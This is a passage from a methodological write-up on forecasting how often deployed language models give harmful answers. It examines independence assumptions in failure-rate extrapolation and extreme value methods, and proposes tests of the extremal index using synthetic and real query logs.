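Some researchers state that their forecasts assume independence. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) samples the same prompts many times to estimate a failure rate, then multiplies that rate by the number of queries in the deployment. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is about 5,400 harmful answers from Google's open model Gemma 3N E4B and about 1,300 from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

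The multiplication gives the expected number of failures even if responses are dependent, although Broadwater calls it a first-order approximation that assumes independent responses. It does assume that the test prompts are as risky on average as the real queries, which is doubtful here because the 90 prompts came from a safety benchmark.

Broadwater warns that a shared model state or problems with the service could make repeated outputs correlated, so the estimate's calculated uncertainty may be too small. Differences between prompts can also make it too small. The estimate for Gemma uses 100 answers to each of 90 prompts. If those 9,000 answers were independent draws from all possible queries, the failure rate of 5.4% would have a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. If each prompt either always or never failed, the answers would give only as much information as 90 independent ones,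 and the standard error would be 2.4 points.

The second case may be closer to the truth. The model generated these answers at a setting where it nearly always picks the most probable next word, so repeated answers to a prompt are probably very similar. When comparing settings, Broadwater calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for the grouping.

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failure. They assume that tasks are independent and come from the same distribution. To make this more plausible, they treat a series of related prompts as one task and assume that each task starts in a new chat without memory.

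This accounts for dependence within a conversation, but a user who retries the same request in a new chat would still create related tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents and long contexts violate the assumption and need a different kind of model. Some of the same researchers later published one such model, the hidden Markov model for long conversations.

The method does include another kind of dependence. A model's results on Python tasks affect the estimate of its failure rate on C++ tasks, because both require similar skills. This lets an assessor learn about one failure rate from another, but it doesn't make one failure on a Python task more likely to be followed by another.

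Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can be far less informative than 2,000 independent trials. This warning is about software testing in general, but Zhao adds that conversation history and shared service state make independence harder to justify for language models. Zhao lists dependence between interactions as an open problem in a proposed research program.

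### Uses of extreme value theory on model outputs

A literature search found no study that applies the extremal index to language model outputs. The search was limited, so such a study may exist.

Researchers have applied other parts of extreme value theory to language model outputs. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the toxicity scores of four models' answers to 30,000 prompts. The shape of the tail, ξ, did not distinguish models that had similar average scores and similarly bad worst cases. The earlier work that Zhou reviews, on tail averages, the tails of reward models, and repeated jailbreak attempts, describes how severe or likely bad outputs are, but not whether they occur together.

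The study also shows that a small sample can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared one model with a copy whose inputs contained random noise. The estimated shapes differed by 0.28, and a goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference fell to 0.009. The pilot used only the 100 highest scores from each version, but reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 from each.

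By the same formula, the standard error of a shape estimated from ten exceedances is about 0.3. The Gumbel-tail method also uses ten scores but assumes a straight tail, which corresponds to a shape of zero. Ten scores are too few to check this assumption. A test of the extremal index therefore has to separate errors in the fitted tail from errors caused by clustering.

### A test with known repetition

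One way to do this is to build deployments in which the amount of repetition is known. A suitable test could work as follows.

1. Take a pool of 100,000 independently written queries with known elicitation probabilities, like those of Jones and colleagues. Set aside 1,000 for evaluation.
2. Build deployments of 10,000 queries from the rest. Use 10,000 different queries in some deployments and 2,000 queries repeated five times in others. In a third kind, repeat the risky queries more often than the safe ones.
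3. Build a separate log for each kind of deployment, and have the forecaster estimate θ from it without knowing how the queries were repeated.
4. Make three forecasts for each deployment: one with θ = 1, one with the estimated θ, and one with the correct θ.
5. Compare the forecasts with the results.

The analyst can evaluate forecasts of the chance of at least one exceedance with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if an exceedance happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

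If one query in 10,000 exceeds a given level, a forecast that assumes independence gives a 63% chance that the worst of 10,000 queries will exceed it. The true chance is about 65% when the 10,000 queries are all different and come from the pool, but 18% when they are 2,000 queries sent five times each. With the repeated queries, the independence forecast would have an average Brier score of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 for a forecast that uses the correct θ.

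One pool yields only nine non-overlapping deployments of 10,000 different queries each. Nineteen pools would yield 171, enough to estimate a 65% chance with a standard error of less than four percentage points.

Testing on exact copies mainly checks the arithmetic, since the analyst knows in advance that θ for the scores is 0.2. Families of paraphrases would be a more useful test because their index is unknown. The deployments without repetition show how much harm an unnecessary correction does. For example, estimating θ as 0.8 when its true value is 1 lowers the forecast from 63% to 55%.

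The test should include sampled outputs as well as elicitation probabilities, because the extremal index can differ between the two. Zhou fixed the thresholds, sample sizes and success criteria before the main experiment, and it would make sense to do the same here.

### The same test on real logs

Artificial repetition can't show how much real queries cluster, so the next step is to repeat the test on logs that record each query's user and time. The evaluation would use earlier queries and the deployments would use later ones, keeping each user's queries together as far as possible.

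Dangerous failures are too rare for this, so the analyst would have to start with a more common behavior, such as giving a false citation. If it occurs once in 10,000 queries, a log of a million queries contains about 100 cases. Cut into 100 deployments of 10,000 queries, the log has one case per deployment on average. The share of deployments without any case would be about

- 37% if the cases are independent
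- 45% if θ = 0.8
- 82% if θ = 0.2

If the deployments are roughly independent of each other, 100 are more than enough to distinguish an extremal index of 0.2 from 1, the value for independent queries. Distinguishing 0.8 from 1 would take nearly 300 deployments, or about three million queries.

Testing the forecast on a shuffled copy of the log would help identify the cause of any forecast error. Shuffling preserves the number of failures but breaks up the clusters. If a forecast that assumes independence is accurate on the shuffled log but not on the original, dependence is the likely cause. If it is inaccurate on both, the problem is probably the estimated failure rate or the fitted tail.

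The logs must contain the original model's answers, because users might have reacted differently to a new model's.
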